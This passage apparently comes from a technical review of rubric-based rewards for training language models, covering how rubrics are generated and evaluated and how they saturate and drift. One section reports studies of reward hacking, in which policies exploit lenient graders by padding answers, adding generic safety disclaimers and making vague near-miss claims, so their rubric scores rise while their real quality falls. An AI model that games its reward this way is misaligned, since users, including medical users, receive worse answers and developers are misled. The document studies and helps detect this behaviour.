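If an answer names Washington but leaves out his two terms, the grader must give full credit or none, and different graders may decide differently. Because the criterion about Canada is loosely worded, an answer that says Toronto could get credit, especially from a small grader that doesn't recognize the error. GPT-4.1 added the repeated criterion when it refined the thrombosis rubric, even though it was instructed to avoid overlap. The repeat raises the value of a correct diagnosis from 3 of 24 points to 6 of 27.

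Liu and colleagues give almost the opposite advice about facts. Under their instructions, a principle is invalid if it refers to any specific fact, name or number, so the repaired criterion about Ottawa would be rejected. The ban stops the generator from copying incidental details of the preferred answer into the rubric, but the judge then has to supply the missing knowledge. Given a principle such as "the response should identify relevant safety risks", a judge might credit a warfarin answer that warns only about an upset stomach. When a small model grades medical answers during training, criteria that contain the facts are probably safer. General principles suit tasks such as creative writing, where quality depends on few facts.

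### Training the generator

A developer can also train a smaller model to write rubrics from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues did this with Rubric-RM, a pair of Qwen-3-8B models. They trained one to imitate the OpenRubrics rubrics and the other to judge pairs of answers with them. Across ten sets of comparisons, Rubric-RM chose the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for the same model without this training and 71.3% for the larger models that had supplied its training examples. The 12.4-point gain comes from training both the rubric writer and the judge, so it doesn't show how much the rubrics improved.

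Training raised accuracy on medical comparisons from 51.8% to 68.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 73.5% on these comparisons without a rubric and 69.9% with one from GPT-4.1-mini, although rubrics raised its average on the ten general sets from 64.9% to 71.3%. A capable judge may already use the right criteria for medical answers, and a mediocre rubric can steer it toward worse ones.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond imitation with Rubric-ARM. After a similar start, this method alternates between training the judge while the rubric generator stays fixed and training the generator while the judge stays fixed. The generator gets a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the answer that the dataset prefers, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't have access to the two answers, so it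 can't simply write a rubric that describes the preferred one.

Rubric-ARM trains the judge first because an untrained judge would often give good rubrics a reward of 0. It averaged 74.8% on the ten sets, and reversing the order lowered this to 72.4%. Small differences may not be reliable, though. The untrained Qwen-3-8B averaged 58.9% in this paper and 57.7% in *OpenRubrics*, but its scores on individual sets differed by up to 14 points between the two.

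The improvement carried over to policies that Xu and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of numerical rewards. On two chat benchmarks, a policy trained with Rubric-ARM's preferences averaged 51.7, compared with 48.6 for one trained with Rubric-RM's and 41.0 before training. Performance also rose steadily over three rounds of DPO, but that is probably a milder test than the long reinforcement learning runs in *Chasing the Tail*.

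*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about long research reports. General rubrics written by people predicted readers' preferences hardly better than chance. Rubrics from prompted generators and from generators trained by imitation did better, but separated accepted from rejected reports only weakly. Training generators with reinforcement learning on human preferences raised accuracy to about 65% of comparisons.

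### How researchers measure rubric quality

The most common test of these generators' rubrics is preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the rubric gives the higher score to the answer that people, or a trusted model, prefer. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as an error, so a coarse rubric that produces many ties can score below 50% even if it ranks few pairs in the wrong order.

A second measure is agreement with expert rubrics. Researchers can check how many of the experts' criteria appear in the generated rubric, or score the same answers with both rubrics and compare the rankings, as *Rubricon* (2026) does. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs with expert rubrics and found that even leading models' rubrics worked considerably worse than the experts'. The ratings in *AdaRubric* were more favorable, perhaps because a rubric can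 look complete to an expert and still fail on hard pairs.

Rubrics that contain more of the experts' criteria don't always predict preferences more accurately. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) measured both for a rubric generator trained by reinforcement learning. On instruction-following prompts, preference accuracy rose from 37.0% when the rubric contained none of the experts' criteria to 72.0% when it contained three. On chat prompts, it stayed between 45% and 58% however many the rubric contained. One explanation is that instructions state their requirements, so experts and generators can find the same ones, whereas people may prefer a chat answer for many reasons.

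The most direct measure of a rubric's quality is the performance of a policy trained on it. This requires a full training run for each rubric-writing method, and the result also depends on the grader, the training algorithm and whoever judges the final answers. Researchers therefore often rely on preference accuracy, but results from Zhang and colleagues show that it can provide little information about training. In this table, the "ordinary" answers come from their policy model before training, and the stronger ones come from Qwen3-8B.

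| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accuracy on stronger answers | Medical win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| One "good" pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| One "great" pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Four "great" pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Four "great" and diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers varies by less than four points, while the win rate varies by almost thirteen. Someone choosing between the two single-pair rubrics by ordinary accuracy would pick the "good" pair, which trained the worse policy. Accuracy on stronger answers is a better but imperfect guide, since the diverse rubrics scored slightly lower on it and trained the best policy. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 prompts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

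The formula for the optimised policy helps explain the mismatch. If two of the original model's answers are drawn at random, both are in the top tenth only 1% of the time, so a rubric could misrank every such pair and lose just one percentage point of accuracy. After training with β = 0.1, both answers would fall in that same tenth in about 40% of random pairs from the policy, and the same errors would affect much of what the policy learns next.

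Preference accuracy also covers only answers already collected, so it can't show how the rubric will score new kinds of answers that the policy writes during training.

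## How policies earn rubric points they do not deserve

A policy can gain undeserved points through grader errors or gaps in the rubric. To distinguish the two, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies on rubrics and had stronger judges regrade the answers as training went on.

### Two graders and a panel of judges

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, open, instruction-tuned model. It trained with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. Each domain had one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

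Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 25 training steps and had each copy answer test prompts. The answers were scored by the training grader and by a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose scores never affected training. The grader and the panel saw the same answers and rubrics, so any difference between their scores came from how they applied the criteria.

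Before training, the team also compared each grader's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually too generous. In science, it credited a criterion the panel rejected in 19.8% of verdicts and denied one the panel credited in 4.4%.

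### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward mixes real improvement with grader errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria, those that the training grader credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. They then ask how many of these all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

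Suppose that, under the original warfarin rubric, the policy's answer at step 100 earns credit only for referring the user to a pharmacist (2 points) and for not telling the father to stop taking warfarin (4 points). At step 125, the policy writes: "Warfarin interacts with many medicines, so give him a normal dose of paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, and ask a pharmacist." The training grader now also credits the safer painkiller (3 points) and the warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding (5 points). The answer never mentions bleeding, so all three judges reject the credit for the warning. The newly credited criteria total 8 points and the rejected one accounts for 5 of them, so the exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. If even one judge had accepted the credit for the warning, the rate would be zero. The experiments sum these weights over 300 test prompts in each domain.

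| Domain | Training grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak grader in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

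The later rise to 65% is better evidence of exploitation than the starting value of 39%, because a rough calculation suggests that about 37% of the credits GPT-4o-mini awarded on medical answers were already wrong before training. On the untrained model's answers, 10.3% of all GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were undeserved credits, but most verdicts denied credit, since the panel gave these answers a reward of only about 0.25. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives about 18%, which is in the middle of the range observed throughout its medical run. Ordinary grading mistakes could therefore account for that whole rate, without any learned exploitation.

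The rate of wrong credits can also rise without their number rising. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong at one checkpoint and 40 of 62 at a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 65% only because there are fewer real improvements. In the weak-grader runs, though, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's reward had stopped. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy was earning more points from its grader while, according to the panel, meeting slightly fewer criteria.

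Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three judges must reject a credit for it to count. That holds only if the judges are right when they agree. Measured against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each of medicine and science, the individual judges had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and their unanimous rejections did about as well. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the expert verdicts give little reason to trust the judges over it when they disagree. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. The evidence of exploitation is therefore much firmer for the weak grader.

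### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave a new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the grader's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the grader was wrong, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented for the warfarin question.

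| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a safer painkiller and gives a dose | "Paracetamol would be safer." |
| The grader assumes something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | "Someone on warfarin shouldn't take ibuprofen." |
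| The grader accepts a related topic or idea | 29.4% | Warns about bleeding | "Ibuprofen can be hard on the kidneys." |

In nearly all the first-row errors, the answer met only half of a two-part criterion, as in the example. Incomplete lists, such as two symptoms where the criterion asks for three, make up only about 3% of all cases. The instructions already told the grader to credit a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, so repeating that is unlikely to help much, but splitting the criterion in two probably would. The second-row errors are harder to prevent by changing the wording, because a language model, like a knowledgeable reader, automatically fills in the reason the answer left out.

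GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same. The mix also changed little between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics, rather than the weaknesses of one model. Two graders are a small sample for that conclusion, and both come from OpenAI. The stable mix does suggest that the policy didn't need a new trick and instead produced more of the vague, nearly sufficient statements that the grader already wrongly credited before training.

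### The reversal on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. This check doesn't depend on the panel or on RubricHub's criteria.

| Training step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

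With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell while the training reward continued to rise. The paper reports that the score lost 25% of its gain up to the peak, but its scores work out to 19%. With the strong grader, the score levelled off from about step 350, although the main text describes it as improving through the final checkpoint.

Even the weakly graded policy finished well above its starting score, so grader error removed only part of the improvement. Each configuration had only one training run. A different random seed might move the peak earlier or later, and the 0.015 difference between the peak and the end is small enough for that to matter. The reversal is more credible because HealthBench and the panel both show the weakly graded policy getting worse late in training.

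### A stopping signal without an outside judge

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. It measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when it is given the criteria.

At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric as part of its instructions and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then calculates how probable each token in those answers would be with the rubric in view and without it. The calculation uses logarithms of the probabilities, averaged over tokens so that long answers don't dominate:

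gap = (average log-probability without the rubric) − (average log-probability with the rubric)

Suppose the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln(0.40) − ln(0.50), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.47, the gap becomes about −0.06. A gap near zero means that the policy would write much the same answer with or without the rubric.

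This comparison is useful only if answers written with the rubric in view score well on it throughout training. In the weak-grader runs, where these answers were most likely to get worse, the panel gave them rewards of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could read the criteria, while the policy that couldn't read them reached only about 0.38 after hundreds of training steps. The model could therefore already write most of what the criteria required, but it had trouble knowing which items a particular rubric would contain.

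Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise quickly and then flatten will often be highly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training grader's reward peaked at or near the end of the run. Across the three policy sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing by the training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

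Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length in the weak medical run and 2.8 times in the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only in the weak run.

However, the gap cannot reveal a missing criterion. It improves as the policy's answers become more like answers written from the rubric, so a policy that has learned a flawed rubric still scores well. In the strong medical run, the gap was still improving near the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the model from before training.

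### When the rubric and an overall judgment disagree

To look for rubric gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final checkpoint of the strong medical run with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel of three models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

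These percentages correspond to 429 and 392 of the 500 prompts. When the paper leaves out ties, 432 prompts remain, and the two preferences are 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those prompts, or 70%, the judges preferred the trained model's answer when they had the rubric and the untrained model's answer when they did not. Both verdicts concern the same pair of answers, so averaging over different prompts could not have produced this reversal.

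The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges found the answers more complete but worse overall. The other runs followed the same pattern, but the overall rating fell less with a strong grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. The science run with the strong grader came closest to parity, with the trained model winning 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

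The conflict was also much milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. The same trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower than the untrained model's. In 33% of the untied comparisons, judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric but the untrained model when they didn't, less than half the share for RubricHub's prompts. The model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so it had more opportunity to exploit their omissions.

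### Rewards for adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they contain and seldom penalise them for what they should have left out. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Over half of that share came from criteria for specific statements, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy, and the rest from criteria for lists, safety disclaimers, style and general topics. Only 8.6% of the weight went to criteria that check for errors or content that should be absent, and 1.1% fitted neither group.

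The imbalance arises because whoever wrote the warfarin rubric could list the facts that a good answer needs, but couldn't list every false or useless sentence that a policy might add. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, partly because HealthBench allows negative points. They gave 22.5% of the weight in their rubrics to criteria for errors and unwanted content.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about errors and unwanted content, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These criteria carry about a twelfth of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the increase in the rubric score. A sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so a policy can learn to add one without learning more medicine.

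The classification has a weakness, because a presence criterion isn't necessarily easy to satisfy. A policy has to know a precise medical fact to earn credit for stating it. Criteria for clear, jargon-free language also count as presence criteria, although padding an answer wouldn't help meet them. The 90.2% is therefore better evidence of how seldom the rubrics penalise anything than of how much reward a policy could earn with filler.

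The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight checkpoints to see whether length rose with the rubric score. They subtracted each prompt's own average from its figures because difficult prompts tend to have both lower scores and more errors, which can hide the effect of training. Within prompts, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had almost no correlation with the criteria about errors and unwanted content.

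The number of incorrect claims also rose with the presence score, with a weaker correlation of 0.20, while the share of claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with it (−0.01). For example, an answer that grows from ten claims with one error to thirty claims with three has more errors but the same error rate. A patient who acts on one of the extra errors is still worse off, but the policy hasn't necessarily become more careless with facts.

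Some of the 0.85-point fall in factual correctness may also be an effect of length, because the judges' instructions base that rating on the number of errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5 and three or four errors earn a 3, so the longer answer in the example would lose two points even at the same error rate.

### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation between presence criteria and worse answers. They did not retrain the policy with reweighted criteria or extra penalties, which would test whether the imbalance causes the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to testing causation because its experiments change the answers and the reward directly. Its medical policy had also declined in training, although its grader came from another company, ByteDance.

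One experiment edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the training reward changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a needless, high-risk test did not lower the reward. This is direct evidence that, at least in medicine, the reward favoured additions and hardly penalised a serious omission. In science, where the criteria require more substance, merely naming an item did not raise the reward. Adding correct material that no criterion required still raised the reward by between 10.8 and 22.7 points in all four fields tested.

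Training had lowered the policy's score on HealthBench's consensus criteria by 28.1 points. Halving the length limit made its answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 of those points. The excess length seems to result from collecting rubric points, and a shorter answer can still contain the wrong things. In one of the paper's examples, the user writes only that their baby has a fever. The trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice on seeking care not be buried in text.

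*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria. The first paper's results support both explanations. Regrouping the existing criteria recovered only about a third of the lost points, and keeping the weighted sum but adding one general criterion recovered almost as many (8.2 points). The added criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so adding it may help less on other measures.

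Pressure towards length also occurs outside medical text. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about sound recordings. Removing the length penalty made their answers grow without limit, with no matching gain in correctness.

### The biases of judges without a rubric

A judge's ratings depend on its instructions even when it works without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told theirs to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those preferences are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged. Different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model.

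Language models also have biases when they grade. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately add biases to a grader to see how policies exploit them. Their paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cites earlier findings that model judges favour long answers, flattery and self-praise. A bias towards length should have helped the trained model, which makes the preference for the untrained one more convincing. However, the instructions may have outweighed the bias.

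Two judges can also reach opposite conclusions about the same answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare answers from trained and untrained models without using a rubric. This table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the answers swapped order.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
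|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges disagree in science because they weigh completeness against length differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's fuller answers, even though it rated almost all of them repetitive or padded in a separate check. GPT-5.6-luna judged that the extra material did not justify the length. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, so training on a rubric doesn't inevitably make answers worse overall. The evidence of harm is most consistent in medicine, but the judges of whole answers there were also language models, and physicians might weigh thoroughness differently.

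### Whether rubrics reduce over-optimisation

These results can be consistent with *Chasing the Tail*, in which Zhang and colleagues claim that rubric rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation. Their refined rubrics only delayed the decline, and a rubric can do that while still having gaps that a policy exploits.

The two studies also started from different models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which lacks the usual instruction training and at first won only 10.8% of medical comparisons with the finished Qwen3-8B. Such a model has so much to learn about answering questions that the benefit can easily outweigh some padding. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model that already answered questions competently, and they compared the result with that starting model. Their model therefore had less room to improve through the rubric, and its answers could lose more focus and brevity.

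GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses in *Chasing the Tail*, so if it undervalued brevity, the win rates could also fail to show a loss of brevity. Its instructions warned against rubrics in which every criterion has the form "the response mentions A", but the most common kind of refinement, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification. New penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. Requiring explicit statements or justifications can help a rubric distinguish the better of two strong answers, but it also gives the policy more items to include.

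## How criteria saturate and drift as the policy improves

A criterion can stop separating answers without any change to its wording, because every answer the policy writes now meets it. This is called saturation. Developers often respond by rewriting the rubric so that it separates the current answers again, but the new criteria may reward something the task doesn't need. Trying to fix saturation is thus a common cause of rubric drift, in which changes to the criteria move them away from the task.

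### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose that after some training, all four answers in a group scored with the warfarin rubric give the ibuprofen warning (5 points) and the referral (2 points), and none incurs the penalty for telling the father to stop taking warfarin. Two of them also name a safer painkiller (3 points). The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

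Deleting the ibuprofen criterion while still dividing by 10 lowers the rewards to 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, but the standard deviation is still 0.15 and the advantages don't change. So the most important criterion, which carries half the points, has no influence on the update.

A criterion that no answer meets cancels in the same way. If the rubric adds 4 points for asking whether the knee is swollen, and no answer includes the question, the denominator rises to 14 and the rewards become 0.71 and 0.50, but the advantages are again +1 and −1. The policy can't learn that the question earns points until one of its answers includes it.

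GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. If all four answers name a painkiller and two omit the referral, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, so the 2-point referral criterion affects the update as much as a 5-point criterion would. The division also amplifies grader errors. If all four answers deserve full marks but the grader wrongly denies one the painkiller points, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. Once the important criteria have saturated, training responds mainly to minor differences and grading mistakes.

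Deleting a saturated criterion removes a protection, because the criterion would separate answers again if the policy started leaving out the warning. Saturation is also measured on a sample, and small samples exaggerate it. *RARE* uses groups of eight answers. When it looked at only four of them, the rate of false findings of saturation was 13.2%, and with six it was 4.7%.

When no answer meets a criterion, the policy may lack the ability or may simply not use it. CoCA, Zhang and colleagues' method for adapting the rubric and the policy together, separates the two cases by having the policy answer each prompt several times with the rubric and several times without it. If some answers meet the criterion, but only when the policy sees the rubric, CoCA leaves the criterion alone and trains the policy to meet it without the rubric. If no answer meets it either way, CoCA relaxes the wording to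 accept partial progress. The relaxed criterion gives the policy something to learn from, but it also deliberately gives credit for half-met requirements, which was the most common grader error in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

### How a useful update turns into drift

Suppose all four warfarin answers earn full marks. Two use headings and two use plain paragraphs. One of the plain answers also asks whether the knee is swollen. A rubric generator looking for differences might reasonably propose two new criteria, one for headings and one for asking about swelling.

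Half of the answers in the group have headings, so the headings criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes-or-no criterion. One answer in four meets the swelling criterion, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. A rule that keeps whichever criterion varies most will therefore keep the headings criterion. The next update then makes headings more common and the question about swelling less common, because the only answer that included the question had no headings. Before long every answer has headings, the criterion saturates, and the generator adds a criterion for another difference, perhaps a summary table. Each revision restores the spread of scores but doesn't make the answers more helpful to the patient.

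Zhang and colleagues warn that length and formatting can come to drive the differences in score. CoCA therefore lets its rewriter tighten a saturated criterion but requires it to preserve the original intent. This rule would exclude both the headings and the question about swelling, since no original criterion concerned either. A method that can fill gaps in a rubric has to allow criteria on new subjects, so something other than this rule has to exclude the irrelevant ones.

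### Adding criteria during training

One cautious approach is to keep the original criteria and add to them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control policy, which is either the original model or the policy from one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair together with the existing rubric and writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses. Its instructions are to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers and to look for answers that exploit loopholes. A second request merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. These count towards the reward before the policy updates. When training returns to the prompt, the algorithm starts again from the original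 rubric, so later criteria don't build on an odd one.

Comparing current answers with one from the control policy can reveal a habit that all the current answers share, such as praising themselves. But once every current answer has the habit, a new criterion against self-praise won't change the policy, because a penalty they all incur cancels out when they are compared with each other. The method has to detect the habit while some current answers are still free of it.

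Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts or 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. One baseline used only the original human-written rubrics, and in another o3-mini added criteria to them after reading single answers instead of pairs. The first two columns below give scores on held-out prompts, graded only on human-written criteria. AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark in which a model judges pairs of answers, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long ones.

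| Training reward | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

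Most of the improvement on the held-out criteria comes simply from adding criteria. Comparing pairs of answers adds at most 0.6 points over reading single answers. Pairs help more on AlpacaEval, where the best policy's win rate is 8.6 points above that of the human-written rubric. Correcting for length reduces that policy's lead to 2.4 points, so longer answers probably explain much of the 8.6-point gap.

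Zhang and colleagues, an outside group with a competing method to promote, compared OnlineRubrics with fixed rubrics. Averaged over seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology, OnlineRubrics scored higher by 0.1 points with Qwen3-4B, 1.4 with Qwen3-8B and 1.3 with Gemma-3-4B. Some benefit seems to carry over to other models, but it is small.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The policy's update then differs from the ideal update by a limited amount:

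error in the update ≤ (a measure of how strongly the policy responds to changes in its parameters) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set. A criterion for headings is outside that set, so it adds an error that the formula leaves out. The result supports adding missing criteria, but it doesn't apply to drift.

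One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. A user with glyoxal in a laboratory wants an economical way to make another compound from it. The experts' criteria are worth 51 positive points, and o3-mini's 13 new criteria add another 43. Some of the new criteria check that the chemistry is plausible, which the answer needs. Another rewards advice on scaling the process beyond the laboratory, which the user didn't ask for. One calls for a concise answer, while several others require extra material. None of the additions is absurd, but together they make up 46% of the available points, so even mildly irrelevant ones can train the policy to stray from the question.

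### Ranking and retiring criteria

If the new criteria carry over from one visit to the next, the list keeps growing and some of them have to go. *DR Tulu*, whose model writes research reports, handles this with two separate lists for each question. The first is permanent. Before training, a program searches the web or scientific papers, and a language model writes criteria from what it finds. The second list changes throughout training, in four steps:

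1. The policy searches for sources and writes eight reports on the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, their search results and the existing criteria, and proposes up to five new criteria for strengths or faults that the list misses.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports on both lists, and the policy updates on the combined reward.
4. The program deletes any changing criterion on which all eight reports scored the same, ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps at most the top five.

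Search results help because a model writing criteria from memory tends to require a topic instead of a specific fact. For example, a criterion may require a report to discuss benchmarks without saying which ones, so an invented benchmark could earn the points. In *DR Tulu*'s analysis, 22% of the criteria written from memory stated something specific, compared with 56% of those based on an initial search and 52% of those added during training. A model with access to search rated the specific claims in these three groups 94%, 97% and 100% factual.

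These more specific criteria improved the trained policy only modestly. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the policy averaged 56.7 on four research benchmarks when the criteria came from a search, 55.6 when they came from memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric for every question. Most of the advantage of search over memory came from HealthBench, where the policy scored 37.9 with search and 34.8 with memory.

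A small experiment shows how updating the criteria during training can catch failures that would be hard to anticipate. The policy, Qwen3-8B, trained on a single request to write a survey of a field of AI research. The only initial criterion required the survey to mention the field's first paper. Some of the policy's answers were Python programs for analysing survey data. In response, the generator added a criterion that penalised code, and such answers became rarer.

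The full model, also based on Qwen3-8B, was first trained on about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, which brought its average on the four benchmarks to 53.9. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 65.6. Removing the changing criteria lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. So the permanent criteria alone could probably have produced most of the improvement. The method also doesn't depend on a stronger model to write and apply the criteria. When Qwen3-8B did both, the policy averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did.

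Ranking criteria by standard deviation has the same weakness as the headings example, because it measures how well a criterion separates reports, not whether the difference matters. The permanent list limits the damage because its criteria always count. Deleting criteria whose scores don't vary causes another problem. Once the policy stops writing Python, every report gets the same score on the criterion about Python, so the program removes it. If the habit returns, the generator has to detect it again.

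### Replacing only what has saturated

*RARE*, published in October 2026, raises another objection to these methods. Rewriting the whole rubric or keeping only the top five criteria may discard many criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones. *RARE* therefore allows a criterion to change only if all eight of the policy's answers have earned full marks on it. It keeps criteria on which every answer does badly, because they may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

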